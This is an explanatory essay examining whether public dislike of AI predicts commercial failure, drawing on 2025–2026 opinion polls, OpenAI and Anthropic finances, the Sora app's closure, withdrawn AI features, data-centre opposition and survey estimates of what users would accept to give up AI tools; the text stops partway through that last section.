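# Does public dislike of AI products predict their commercial failure?

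## Approval, use and revenue: what each measures and where each stands

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that answers questions, drafts text, writes code and does other tasks when asked in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic), Copilot (Microsoft) and Meta AI (Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp). Use of these products has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but opinion of AI has recently worsened. In 2026, more Americans used AI assistants than a year earlier, and more thought the technology harmful. Some observers expect this dislike to end in commercial failure. Whether they are right depends partly on the meanings of dislike, use and failure, which public debate often fails to distinguish.

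In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults about both their use of chatbots and their opinion of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. In the same survey, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected a negative effect, and 31% expected good and bad in equal measure.

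Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one, and in 2026 it reported the share who say they "ever use" them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up would have said yes to the old question but might say no to the new one, so the change probably did not inflate the rise, though the exact size is uncertain. NORC, a research organisation, asked Americans the same question three times in 2025 and also found that use increased. According to its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI in their private lives fell from 51% in April to 38% in November, and daily use rose from about 15% to 21%. Most of that change came before August.

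### What the polls found

Approval means a favourable opinion of AI, or of an AI company, as measured by polls. Pollsters ask different questions to measure it. Pew and NORC ask how people expect AI to affect society, Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, and NBC News asks whether people view AI positively or negatively. Their percentages therefore can't be compared directly, and only repeating the same question can show a trend.

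In an NBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between February 27 and March 3, 2026, 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, according to Angelo (2026), *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*. Among the people, parties and institutions that NBC asked about, only the Democratic Party and Iran had a worse balance of views. These figures cover a single point in time. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of 1,397 respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% the year before, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Over the same year, the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%.

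The longest of these series, from Gallup and Bentley University, shows disapproval returning to about its 2023 level rather than approval collapsing. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good at 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Meanwhile, the share who use ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44% on Pew's count (with the same sort of wording change). Hostility near 40% was therefore compatible with use more than doubling.

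AI's critics and users are to some extent different people, which helps reconcile the trends, but many people are both. In a November 2025 NORC survey, 66% of daily users expected AI to make American society better, compared with 19% of people who never used it. When each group's answers are weighted by its size, about 30% of all adults used AI in their private lives and expected it to make society worse, compared with about 25% who expected the same and never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds trust. It may be right, but people who already like AI are also more likely to start using it, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two effects.

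Differences by age suggest that familiarity with AI does not make people approve of it. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but Pew found that those under 30 were the most pessimistic about AI, with 48% expecting it to harm society. Gallup found its largest shift in opinion in the same age group. The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who see more harm than good in AI rose from 36% to 47% in a year, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

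All of these polls are American, but the companies' user counts are worldwide, so growth abroad could in principle hide a decline in American use. Pew's and NORC's figures rule out a decline in total US use, at least up to February 2026.

### Five things that can move apart

**Approval of AI** is an opinion about the technology as a whole, and people can hold it without thinking of any product. Much of that opinion is about AI's effects on other people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 69% of employed respondents were not especially worried about their own. Pew found a smaller gap, with 40% expecting harm to society and 31% expecting harm to themselves.

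**Approval of a company** is narrower than approval of AI, because someone who dislikes one AI company can switch to a competitor's assistant, while someone who dislikes AI as such can only leave the market. National polls mostly ask about companies as a class (about six in ten adults told Pew that they lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly), so their results don't distinguish dislike of one company from dislike of AI. OpenAI's move into advertising is a better test of hostility to a single firm. In February 2026 the company began to show ads in ChatGPT, an idea that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called "unsettling". Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that many users were furious. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month and about 1.2 billion by December. Some of the angry users may well have left, but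 too few to stop the growth. With that many users, a backlash (public, organised or widely shared hostility to a product, company or technology) can be intense and still be hard to detect in total user numbers.

**Satisfaction** is how well users say a particular product serves them. Pew measured something close to this for chatbots in general. It found that 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since only 49% of adults use chatbots, roughly six users in ten see a gain and one in ten a loss. Yet the same public is pessimistic about AI's effect on society by more than two to one. The balance is less favorable for creativity (21% helped, 11% hurt) and slightly negative for relationships. Satisfaction also doesn't require much trust in the product. In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% of respondents doubted AI's accuracy, unchanged from the year before, even as use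 for research rose.

**Use** can mean at least three things: having ever used an assistant, using it daily, or taking most of one's tasks to it. Pew found that about half of chatbot users, or 24% of adults, use one every day. Its figures by brand are for any use: 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI) and 6% for Claude. These add up to 113%, while only 49% of adults use chatbots, so the average user names more than two. The brand figures therefore don't measure how many people use each assistant as their main one. Gemini's 24% could include many people who take most of their tasks to ChatGPT, or very few.

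**Revenue** is what customers pay, and it doesn't necessarily rise with the number of users. Six percent of American adults use Claude, but its maker, Anthropic, had more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### Users and revenue in late 2026

The two largest published user counts cover different periods, a week for ChatGPT and a month for Google's Gemini app. ChatGPT passed one billion active users around the end of July 2026, later than OpenAI had planned. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) cites American press reports that attribute the delay to growing competition. By December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Gemini passed one billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than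 a year earlier, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, so it can't be smaller than the weekly count for the same product. ChatGPT must therefore have at least 1.2 billion monthly users, at least 200 million more than Gemini.

Most of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing. OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying subscribers in December, about one weekly user in twelve. That is up roughly 70% in nine months, from about 59 million in February. OpenAI reported only 50 million in February, but Faisal points out that this figure left out business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item on the December announcement, gives more than 9 million paying business users for February.

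Free users bring in little revenue. Landymore reports that in August OpenAI's advertising was on course for $1 billion a year. That is about a dollar a year for each of the more than 900 million weekly users who did not pay, and OpenAI has to buy the computing power for every answer they receive. Businesses accounted for more than half of OpenAI's revenue by November.

Anthropic's business leans even further the same way. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, the unit AI companies use to measure the text and data their models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A software firm that runs Claude on its code all day may spend more than thousands of people who ask it for recipes combined. The table combines third-quarter results from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter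 as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) with Pew's usage figures. The adjusted operating margin is operating profit or loss as a share of revenue, excluding certain costs such as pay in shares.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| US adults who use its assistant (February 2026) | 44% | 6% |

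The revenue gap is somewhat smaller than it looks because, as Dina notes, Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The difference in margins is harder to attribute to accounting. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, although its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The third-quarter figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Including that pay brings the loss to about $13.5 billion.

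Anthropic is much nearer to breaking even. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) cites the company's stock market listing prospectus, which shows a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs more than capacity under long contracts, and also to $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. Its net losses are far larger but less informative, because $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half of 2026 was an accounting adjustment that followed from its own rising valuation (*The Register*, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*).

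From here on, a product counts as a commercial failure if its maker withdraws it, if it cannot earn enough to be kept going, or if it loses most of its users to rivals. ChatGPT has not been withdrawn or lost most of its users. Whether it can earn enough is still open, and its 1.2 billion weekly users do not settle the question, because a large free audience adds costs as well as possible customers. Whether a product can be kept going also depends on who funds it. OpenAI needs investors willing to cover the gap between its revenue and its costs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made $40.6 billion in operating income in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and can fund Gemini for a long time whatever Gemini earns.

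Nothing in these accounts links the losses to public dislike. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year, but its costs still exceed its revenue. Price competition has done measurable damage. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters. If OpenAI ran out of money next year, that alone would not prove right anyone who had predicted it from opinion polls. Dislike would be the cause only if it had driven away customers, forced prices down or raised costs.

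### Why people might use what they dislike

Several features of a market can keep people using a product they think poorly of. A default is the option a person gets without choosing, such as the AI summary at the top of search results, which 60% of American adults say they read. Bundling is supplying an AI product together with one people already want. A switching cost is the money, time, effort or data a user loses by moving to a rival product. Multihoming is regularly using more than one rival product. Where it is common, a company can lose most of a customer's business and still count them as a user. An outside option is what a person can do instead of using the product, such as doing the task by hand or asking a colleague.

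There are three competing explanations for why use is rising while approval is low. The first is that dislike is a leading indicator, and that novelty and free access have raised use for now but hostility will eventually drive customers away and make the products fail. The second is that rising use and low approval are consistent, because people judge the tools by what the tools do for them and judge AI by what they fear it will do to jobs, privacy and everyone else. The third is that many people use AI without really wanting to, because it arrives by default or in a bundle, because their employer or classmates expect it, or because they would be worse off if they alone abstained. All three can apply to the same person, such as a student who likes ChatGPT for revision, resents Copilot in a word processor and would cancel a subscription over the next scandal.

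## The view that public dislike predicts commercial failure

The view that dislike of AI will end in commercial failure rests on three premises:

1. People who dislike AI use it less than they otherwise would.
2. Their refusal lasts, or spreads to other people.
3. AI products then lose revenue that they need to survive.

The argument requires all three to be true. People can refuse a product for decades without persuading anyone else, and a company can lose millions of users who never paid it anything. But the argument can hold even if use hasn't fallen yet, provided that novelty and free access are temporarily keeping use high.

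Landymore, in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, calls the technology's unpopularity "a real problem for AI's long-term staying power" and asks whether an industry that no one likes will keep enough customers. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) extends this worry to the stock market, where companies that ignored public hostility will have to show shareholders growth every quarter. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Who Asked For This?*, argues that pushing AI on ordinary users without a clear benefit to them is unsustainable. One reader replied that nobody had asked for the iPod either. Smashing Magazine's *No, People Don’t Want More AI In Their Life* (2026), written for web designers, argues that many AI features added to existing products cost a lot to build, attract few users and keep even fewer.

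Landymore and Axios write about public approval of AI, while Newport and Smashing Magazine write mostly about users' satisfaction with AI products. A useless feature would fail even if the public liked AI, so its failure is weak evidence that public disapproval makes products fail.

Ed Zitron, probably the best-known predictor of an AI crash, bases his argument on companies' finances and hardly mentions public opinion. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he argues that the industry is a bubble, meaning that investors have paid for earnings that will not arrive. When an interviewer for the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's biggest skeptic sees a bubble* mentioned the billions that corporations spend on AI licences, Zitron asked where the number came from and objected that Anthropic did not break down its revenue by customer. The Argument's *AI's biggest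 critic has lost the plot* responded that the bubble case has to depend on revenue, because a company can blunder constantly and still make a great deal of money.

### Whether dislike keeps individuals away

Pew put five possible reasons to the 51% of American adults who never use chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, reported these answers:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
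|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concern about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Complaints about privacy and accuracy concern the products themselves, and companies could in principle address them. Lack of interest is harder to interpret because it may be a polite form of dislike or may mean that the person has nothing to ask a chatbot. Pew did not offer harm to jobs, society or the environment as a reason, so the answers do not measure how many people avoid chatbots because they disapprove of AI as a whole.

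Pew found that 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who thought it not at all likely. Another 16% called it somewhat likely, 5% very or extremely likely, and 12% were unsure. About a third of all American adults therefore do not use chatbots and do not expect to. This supports the second premise's claim that refusal will persist, but there is little sign that it is spreading. In net terms, almost a quarter of those who did not use chatbots in the summer of 2024 had started by February 2026, though the question wording changed, as mentioned earlier. Refusal limits how far the products can grow, but it does not take revenue away, since most non-users were probably never customers.

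The age pattern runs against the first premise. These are Pew's figures from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*:

| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use daily, 2026 | Expect AI to harm society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 48% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 35% |

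Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group and also the most likely to use chatbots. Among them, people who expect harm outnumber those who expect benefit by more than three to one, compared with a little over two to one in every other age group, so older people's greater uncertainty does not explain the difference in pessimism.

Still, comparing age groups can mislead about individuals. Young people may use AI more because they study or work more on screens, and within each age group, critics of AI may still use it less than their peers. Use is also growing more slowly among young people. Chatbot use rose by 11 points among adults under 30 and by 20 points among those aged 30 to 49, and in the most recent year ChatGPT use rose in every age group except the youngest. Dislike could explain the slower growth, but so could the fact that two-thirds of young adults already use chatbots,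 which leaves fewer people to adopt them.

Studies that compare individuals mostly find the link that the first premise predicts, but its strength depends on who is asked and how dislike is defined. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed 9,172 answers to a British government survey from 2023 and 2024, when about 17% of respondents used generative AI at least once a week. Worry about AI's effects on society was associated with less frequent use, particularly among women. It was among the strongest predictors of AI use for women and mattered less for men. The widest gaps between men's and women's use, more than 45 percentage points, appeared among young, digitally skilled people who were very worried, so more than 45% of the men in that group must have been using AI.

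In some groups, most people who think badly of AI still use it. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) covers 634 students at Middlebury College, a small American liberal arts college. Depending on the question, between 69% and 85% of students with negative views had used AI during the semester, compared with 87% to 100% of those with positive views. Losing the additional non-users among students with negative views would therefore have little effect on a company's business on that campus.

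Worry makes even less difference in a larger American survey. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives results from 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. Half of all adults described themselves as worried about AI, and so did 48% of daily users, which puts the figure for everyone else at about 51%. NORC found daily users far more hopeful about AI than people who never use it, yet in the Rutgers survey they were about as worried as everyone else. Worry may simply be a poor measure of dislike, because people also worry about things they depend on. (The Rutgers researchers drew on online volunteers and weighted the answers to match the population, so small differences deserve caution.)

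None of these comparisons shows whether opinion or use changed first. Stephany and Duszynski matched people in the 2023 survey with similar people in the 2024 survey and found that greater optimism went with a larger rise in women's use, but the two surveys reached different people. A direct test would measure attitudes in one year and use in the next, and compare people who started with the same level of use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) comes closest, with surveys of the same 114 adults in 2024 and August 2025. Their reliance on AI rose over the year, while their positive and negative attitudes both weakened. However, the study was designed to predict problematic use and did not test whether attitudes predicted later use. Its participants were also unusual, because 69 of them had taken part in an experiment that had them talk to an AI assistant every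 day for five weeks.

### Why rising totals settle so little

The national figures can't replace these studies, because use can rise while opinion worsens even if dislike keeps people away, as an invented example shows.

| | Share who dislike AI | Share of them who use it | Share of the rest who use it | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 40% | 20% | 50% | 38% |
| Year two | 55% | 35% | 65% | 48.5% |

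In year one, 40% of people dislike AI. Of these, 20% use it, compared with 50% of everyone else, so total use is 38% (0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 50%). In year two, 55% dislike AI. Of these, 35% use it, compared with 65% of everyone else, so total use is 48.5% (0.55 × 35% + 0.45 × 65%). People who dislike AI are 30 points less likely to use it in both years, but total use still rises by 10.5 points because the products become useful enough to raise use in both groups.

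If dislike causes the 30-point difference, its spread slowed growth. Use would have reached 53% with year one's opinions and year two's higher rates, so worsening opinion reduced growth by 4.5 points, a real loss but far from a collapse. If the rates then stopped rising, dislike would have to climb from 55% to 90% of the population before total use fell back to 38%. A steady gap in use between critics and everyone else therefore cannot do much damage to a popular product. Dislike would ruin it only if people who already dislike AI started giving it up.

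The same table is also consistent with dislike having no effect. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 people, 800 dislike AI in year one, and 160 of them use it. Over the year, another 300 come to dislike it, including 225 who already use it and continue as before. In year two, 385 of the 1,100 people who dislike AI use it, or 35%. No critic has taken up AI and no user has dropped it, so all the growth came from people with no objection to AI.

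Real surveys that use a new sample each time have the same limitation. Conjointly's *Americans are using AI, but they still don’t trust it* draws on 14 rounds of polling by a market research firm. Frequent ChatGPT use rose from 11% in June 2023 to 23% in December 2025, while support for halting AI development did not weaken. These results would look much the same whether dislike had slowed the growth in use or had no effect on it.

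### The Sora app

OpenAI's Sora is the most prominent AI product to have been both loudly criticized and discontinued early. OpenAI presented the first Sora model, which generates video from written descriptions, in early 2024. In September 2025 it launched an app that let people put themselves into short AI videos and share them in a feed like TikTok's. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, the app topped the chart in Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

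Excitement about Sora faded quickly. ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months* cites a two-thirds fall in downloads, from about 3.33 million in November to 1.13 million in February. It also cites an estimate by Appfigures, an app analytics firm, that in-app purchases brought in about $2.1 million. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost 5,000 times that amount.

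Criticism of Sora began while the app was still a hit. Advocacy groups and academics warned of realistic fake videos and of sexual or humiliating images made without consent, as AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) recounts in part. Users made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things, and OpenAI restricted such videos only after family estates and an actors' union protested. Disney, by contrast, agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced it would close the app, and the Disney deal ended before any money changed hands.

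OpenAI explained that it wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power. All the leading AI companies were short of processors, and video takes a lot of processing. The week before, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, had told employees to pause "side quests" and focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. Axios also reported that ChatGPT would not offer video generation. ContentGrip reported the opposite, but Disney's statement that OpenAI was leaving "the video generation business" supports Axios' report. OpenAI could have closed the feed and kept the generator if the feed's unpopularity had been its only problem.

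Public dislike may still have contributed to Sora's closure. Axios notes that the closure removed a category of copyright and safety risk before a possible stock market listing, and those risks came partly from people who objected to what the app did to them or their relatives. The restrictions that followed their protests may also have made the app less fun. But most of these critics were not customers, and they objected to Sora in particular. Falling downloads show that fewer new customers were arriving, but not why, or how many earlier users had left.

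A comparison with ChatGPT suggests that money mattered more than the outcry in OpenAI's decision to close Sora. OpenAI also faces lawsuits from families who say that relatives harmed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT. Those lawsuits threaten its reputation at least as seriously, yet it has kept ChatGPT, which has a huge audience and brings in billions of dollars. Sora used scarce processors and earned almost nothing, and OpenAI would probably have closed it for that reason even without any protest. Sora counts as a commercial failure, and anyone who predicted its closure from the outcry in 2025 was right, but the outcry was probably not the main cause.

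### What a fair test would count

In July 2026, complaints led Meta to withdraw an AI feature within days. On July 7 the company launched a tool that let people generate images using public Instagram accounts, with account holders included unless they opted out. *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the actor Hannah Einbinder and, on July 9, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Instagram users to turn the feature off, and that Meta withdrew it on July 10, conceding that it had "missed the mark". Three days is too short for poor retention or high costs to explain the decision. Later that month Google pulled an AI feature from Google Earth after a single day, and *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) presents this as part of the same backlash.

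Other products have survived criticism. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, complains that companies are force-feeding AI to American consumers, with Google as his main example. Google still puts AI summaries above its search results. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group but also the most likely to read the summaries, with 72% doing so, compared with 38% of those aged 65 and over. ChatGPT kept growing after it introduced advertisements that infuriated many of its users.

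Meta could easily drop its Instagram tool because the tool was three days old and Instagram did not depend on it. Search summaries matter far more to Google's plans, as does advertising to OpenAI's. Complaints may therefore be more likely to make a company remove a small, new feature than a product it has built its business around. Four cases are too few to establish this, but it would be worth testing.

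Testing this view requires comparing failure rates for products that did and didn't provoke a backlash, so a longer list of withdrawn products would not be enough. Suppose companies launch 100 AI products in a year, 20 provoke a backlash, and the companies withdraw five of those 20. If they also quietly withdraw 20 of the other 80, the failure rate is 25% in both groups, and backlash predicts nothing. If they withdraw only four of the other 80, that group's failure rate is 5%, and backlash is a strong warning sign. The comparison therefore depends on the number of quiet failures, which get little coverage. Smashing Magazine's remark about low adoption and retention suggests that there are many. On the day it announced the end of Sora, OpenAI also retreated from handling purchases for shoppers, a change Axios attributes to the same shift in strategy.

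The test would also have to adjust for the number of users. A product with a billion users will attract more complaints than one with a thousand, even if a smaller proportion of its users are unhappy, so a raw count of complaints could predict success.

A prediction needs a date and a result that could prove it wrong. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu found that Zitron had called Google's target of 500 million Gemini users so unrealistic that someone should have lost their job over it. Gemini reached 750 million by the end of the year in question. Luu declined to score Zitron's forecast that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, because it ruled out almost nothing. Zitron's error about Gemini doesn't refute the argument from dislike, because he wasn't making that argument. But it shows the risk of predicting user counts, which, as Luu points out, Google can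 raise by putting Gemini into more of its products. Revenue, or the number of people who make an assistant their main tool, would be harder to inflate in that way.

### Costs imposed through politics

People who dislike AI can also make it more expensive, even if they keep using AI products. AI companies need data centres, the large buildings full of processors that train and run their models. These need land, electricity and permits, and neighbours and voters can influence all three.

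In 2025, 48 data-centre projects worth more than $150 billion were blocked or delayed, according to CNBC figures cited by Axios. In April 2026 legislators in Maine were advancing a statewide ban, and in Missouri voters removed half of a city council over a $6 billion data centre, which the city then blocked. The $150 billion figure overstates the damage, because it includes delays as well as cancellations and because a developer who loses one site can often build on another. A state ban rules out more alternative sites than a town's refusal does, and a national limit would rule out even more. In *The growing AI backlash*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus predicts that hostility to AI will be a major factor in the 2028 presidential election.

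If new data centres open late, computing power becomes scarcer and more expensive. OpenAI closed Sora partly to free processors for other work, and Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power that it had bought at short notice. Neither company traced its shortage to local opposition, and demand for AI was growing fast enough to strain supply anyway, but each further delay makes shortages worse. Products that use a lot of computing power and earn little, such as free chatbots and video generators, would be affected first, and a company that depends on investors' money would have trouble sooner than Alphabet.

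Higher costs of this kind would fall on popular and unpopular AI companies alike, since a shortage of processors raises the price for everyone who rents them. Approval ratings also may not predict well where these costs will arise. Futurism's *Silicon Sour* describes rural communities that organised throughout 2025 against data centres, which critics blame for polluted air and soaring electricity bills. People who use ChatGPT every day can object to these effects as strongly as people who have never used it.

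## The view that people value the tools while disliking their effects on society

According to the second explanation, most of the gap between use and approval exists because people keep using tools that help them, whatever they think AI does to society. Someone can consistently use ChatGPT every day and campaign against a data centre planned at the edge of town. If so, low approval is no reason to expect use to fall.

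The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z invests in AI companies, holds a blunt version of this view. According to *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, he thinks American voters sound "in a total panic" in surveys, but their revealed preferences (what they choose to do) show that "they're all using AI". He expects their behaviour to win out over their stated fears. "All" is an exaggeration, since 51% of American adults do not use chatbots, and people who use a tool can still have sincere fears about it. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026), a blog post, takes the fears more seriously. It describes AI as both useful and unethical, and criticises each side of the debate for admitting only one of the two.

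Many people hold both opinions. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) cites a national survey from December 2025 in which 70% of respondents were concerned about the growing use of AI and 77% said they used it. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have reported both. By the same arithmetic, at least 24% were concerned about AI but comfortable using it.

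### Private benefit and social judgement

The private benefit of an assistant is what a person gains from using it, minus the downsides for them. A social judgement is an opinion about how everyone's combined use affects society. The two can differ because one person's decision not to use an assistant barely changes that combined effect.

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents and an AI assistant is worth $10 a month to each of them. Each resident's use also costs every other resident two cents a month, perhaps through higher electricity bills. If everyone uses it, each person gains $10 but bears $19.98 in costs from the other 999, which leaves them $9.98 worse off than if the assistant did not exist. A resident who gives it up alone loses the $10 and still bears the $19.98. All 1,000 could therefore truthfully tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good and still have good reason to keep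 using it. They might also vote to ban it, because a ban would stop everyone else from using it too.

In this example, approval falls as use rises because each new user adds to the harm. The assistant's value to a resident doesn't depend on who else has it. When a product's value does depend on who else uses it, as when students need AI to keep up with classmates who use it, the result can be a product market trap, in which people use something they would prefer didn't exist.

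Newcomer's *Recent Polls Show Job Fears & Lack of Oversight Driving Negative Views* reviewed 13 polls and found that job loss was by far the biggest fear. That fear is about everyone's combined use of AI, since people can't protect their jobs by closing their own ChatGPT accounts. On privacy, Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of Americans expect the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Avoiding AI products doesn't stop a bank or hospital from feeding a person's records into AI, but it does keep that person's questions out of a chatbot's logs. Privacy is therefore partly a concern about using the products oneself, and many non-users give it as a reason for staying away.

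People who answer polls about AI may not have assistants in mind. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* argues that the answers depend partly on what people take "AI" to mean. It compares two American polls from 2025. Ipsos found that 42% said AI's benefits outweigh its costs and 41% said the reverse, while Pew found 50% concerned and 10% excited.

### What users say they gain

The productivity figures mentioned earlier came from a set of Pew questions about what chatbots do for people personally. Converted from shares of all adults to shares of chatbot users, the answers are approximately:

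| Effect of chatbots on the user's own... | Helps | Hurts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 61% | 10% | 29% |
| Knowledge (how informed they are) | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Creativity | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Happiness | 16% | 10% | 73% |
| Relationships | 12% | 14% | 71% |

Users say chatbots mainly help them get things done and find things out, which is also what they mostly use chatbots for. Few think chatbots make them happier.

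Creativity shows the contrast between self and society most clearly. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that Americans saw AI as harming human creativity. A year later, users were twice as likely to say that chatbots helped their own creativity as to say they hurt it. The first question is about AI and people in general and the second is about chatbots and oneself, but this explanation relies on that difference.

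Many people expect AI to harm them personally in the future, so "good for me, bad for society" is too simple a summary. In Pew's survey, 31% expected AI to harm them personally over the next 20 years, while 23% expected to benefit. National Journal's *The AI paradox* attributes the unease more to possible future effects than to present ones. The explanation still holds, because a worker who saves an hour today with a tool that may replace them in 2035 gains nothing by refusing the hour. But it is less reassuring for AI companies, because the harms people expect later may arrive.

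### What users would accept to give the tools up

People can say that a chatbot helps them without giving anything up, so economists measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they have. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated it for AI tools in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), using two online surveys of American adults, one of 1,491 people in July 2025 and one of 1,908 in March 2026. Both surveys excluded anyone who had never used generative AI.

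Each respondent answered one yes-or-no question about whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a stated sum. They didn't have to name a price themselves, which people find hard to do. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The roughly 270 people who saw $10 should therefore resemble the 270 who saw $200, and any difference in their answers should come from the money.

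The researchers then fitted a logit model, a standard S-shaped curve for yes-or-no choices, in which the probability of accepting an offer of *p* dollars is

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

Here α sets how willing people are to quit at low offers, and β sets how fast acceptance rises with the offer. Because of the logarithm, raising the offer from $10 to $20 has the same effect in the formula as raising it from $100 to $200.

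The median is the offer that half of users would accept. The formula gives one half when α + β ln *p* is zero, so the median is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals. A user who would hold out for $80 refuses every offer below $80 and so adds $80 to the total, which is then averaged over all users. The researchers stopped at $500, their highest offer, so a user who would hold out for $5,000 counts as $500.

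| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Total value to users, per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The total for 2026 is $124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months, or about $172 billion. It rose by $56 billion between the surveys. About $31 billion of that came from higher valuations, $19 billion from new users and $5 billion from the interaction of the two. Disapproval of AI rose in Gallup's polls over roughly the same period. On average, users valued the tools more while the public thought worse of the technology, as this explanation predicts.

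That pattern has since weakened a little. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The total rose because the number of users grew, while the value per user fell slightly after March. Late adopters may use AI less, which would lower the average even if no one changed their mind.

### The typical user and the enthusiast

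The mean for 2026 is almost 11 times the median. Solving the two formulas for the published figures gives α of about −1.0 and β of about 0.41, and those values imply the following shares:

| Offer for one month without AI tools | Users who would refuse it |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

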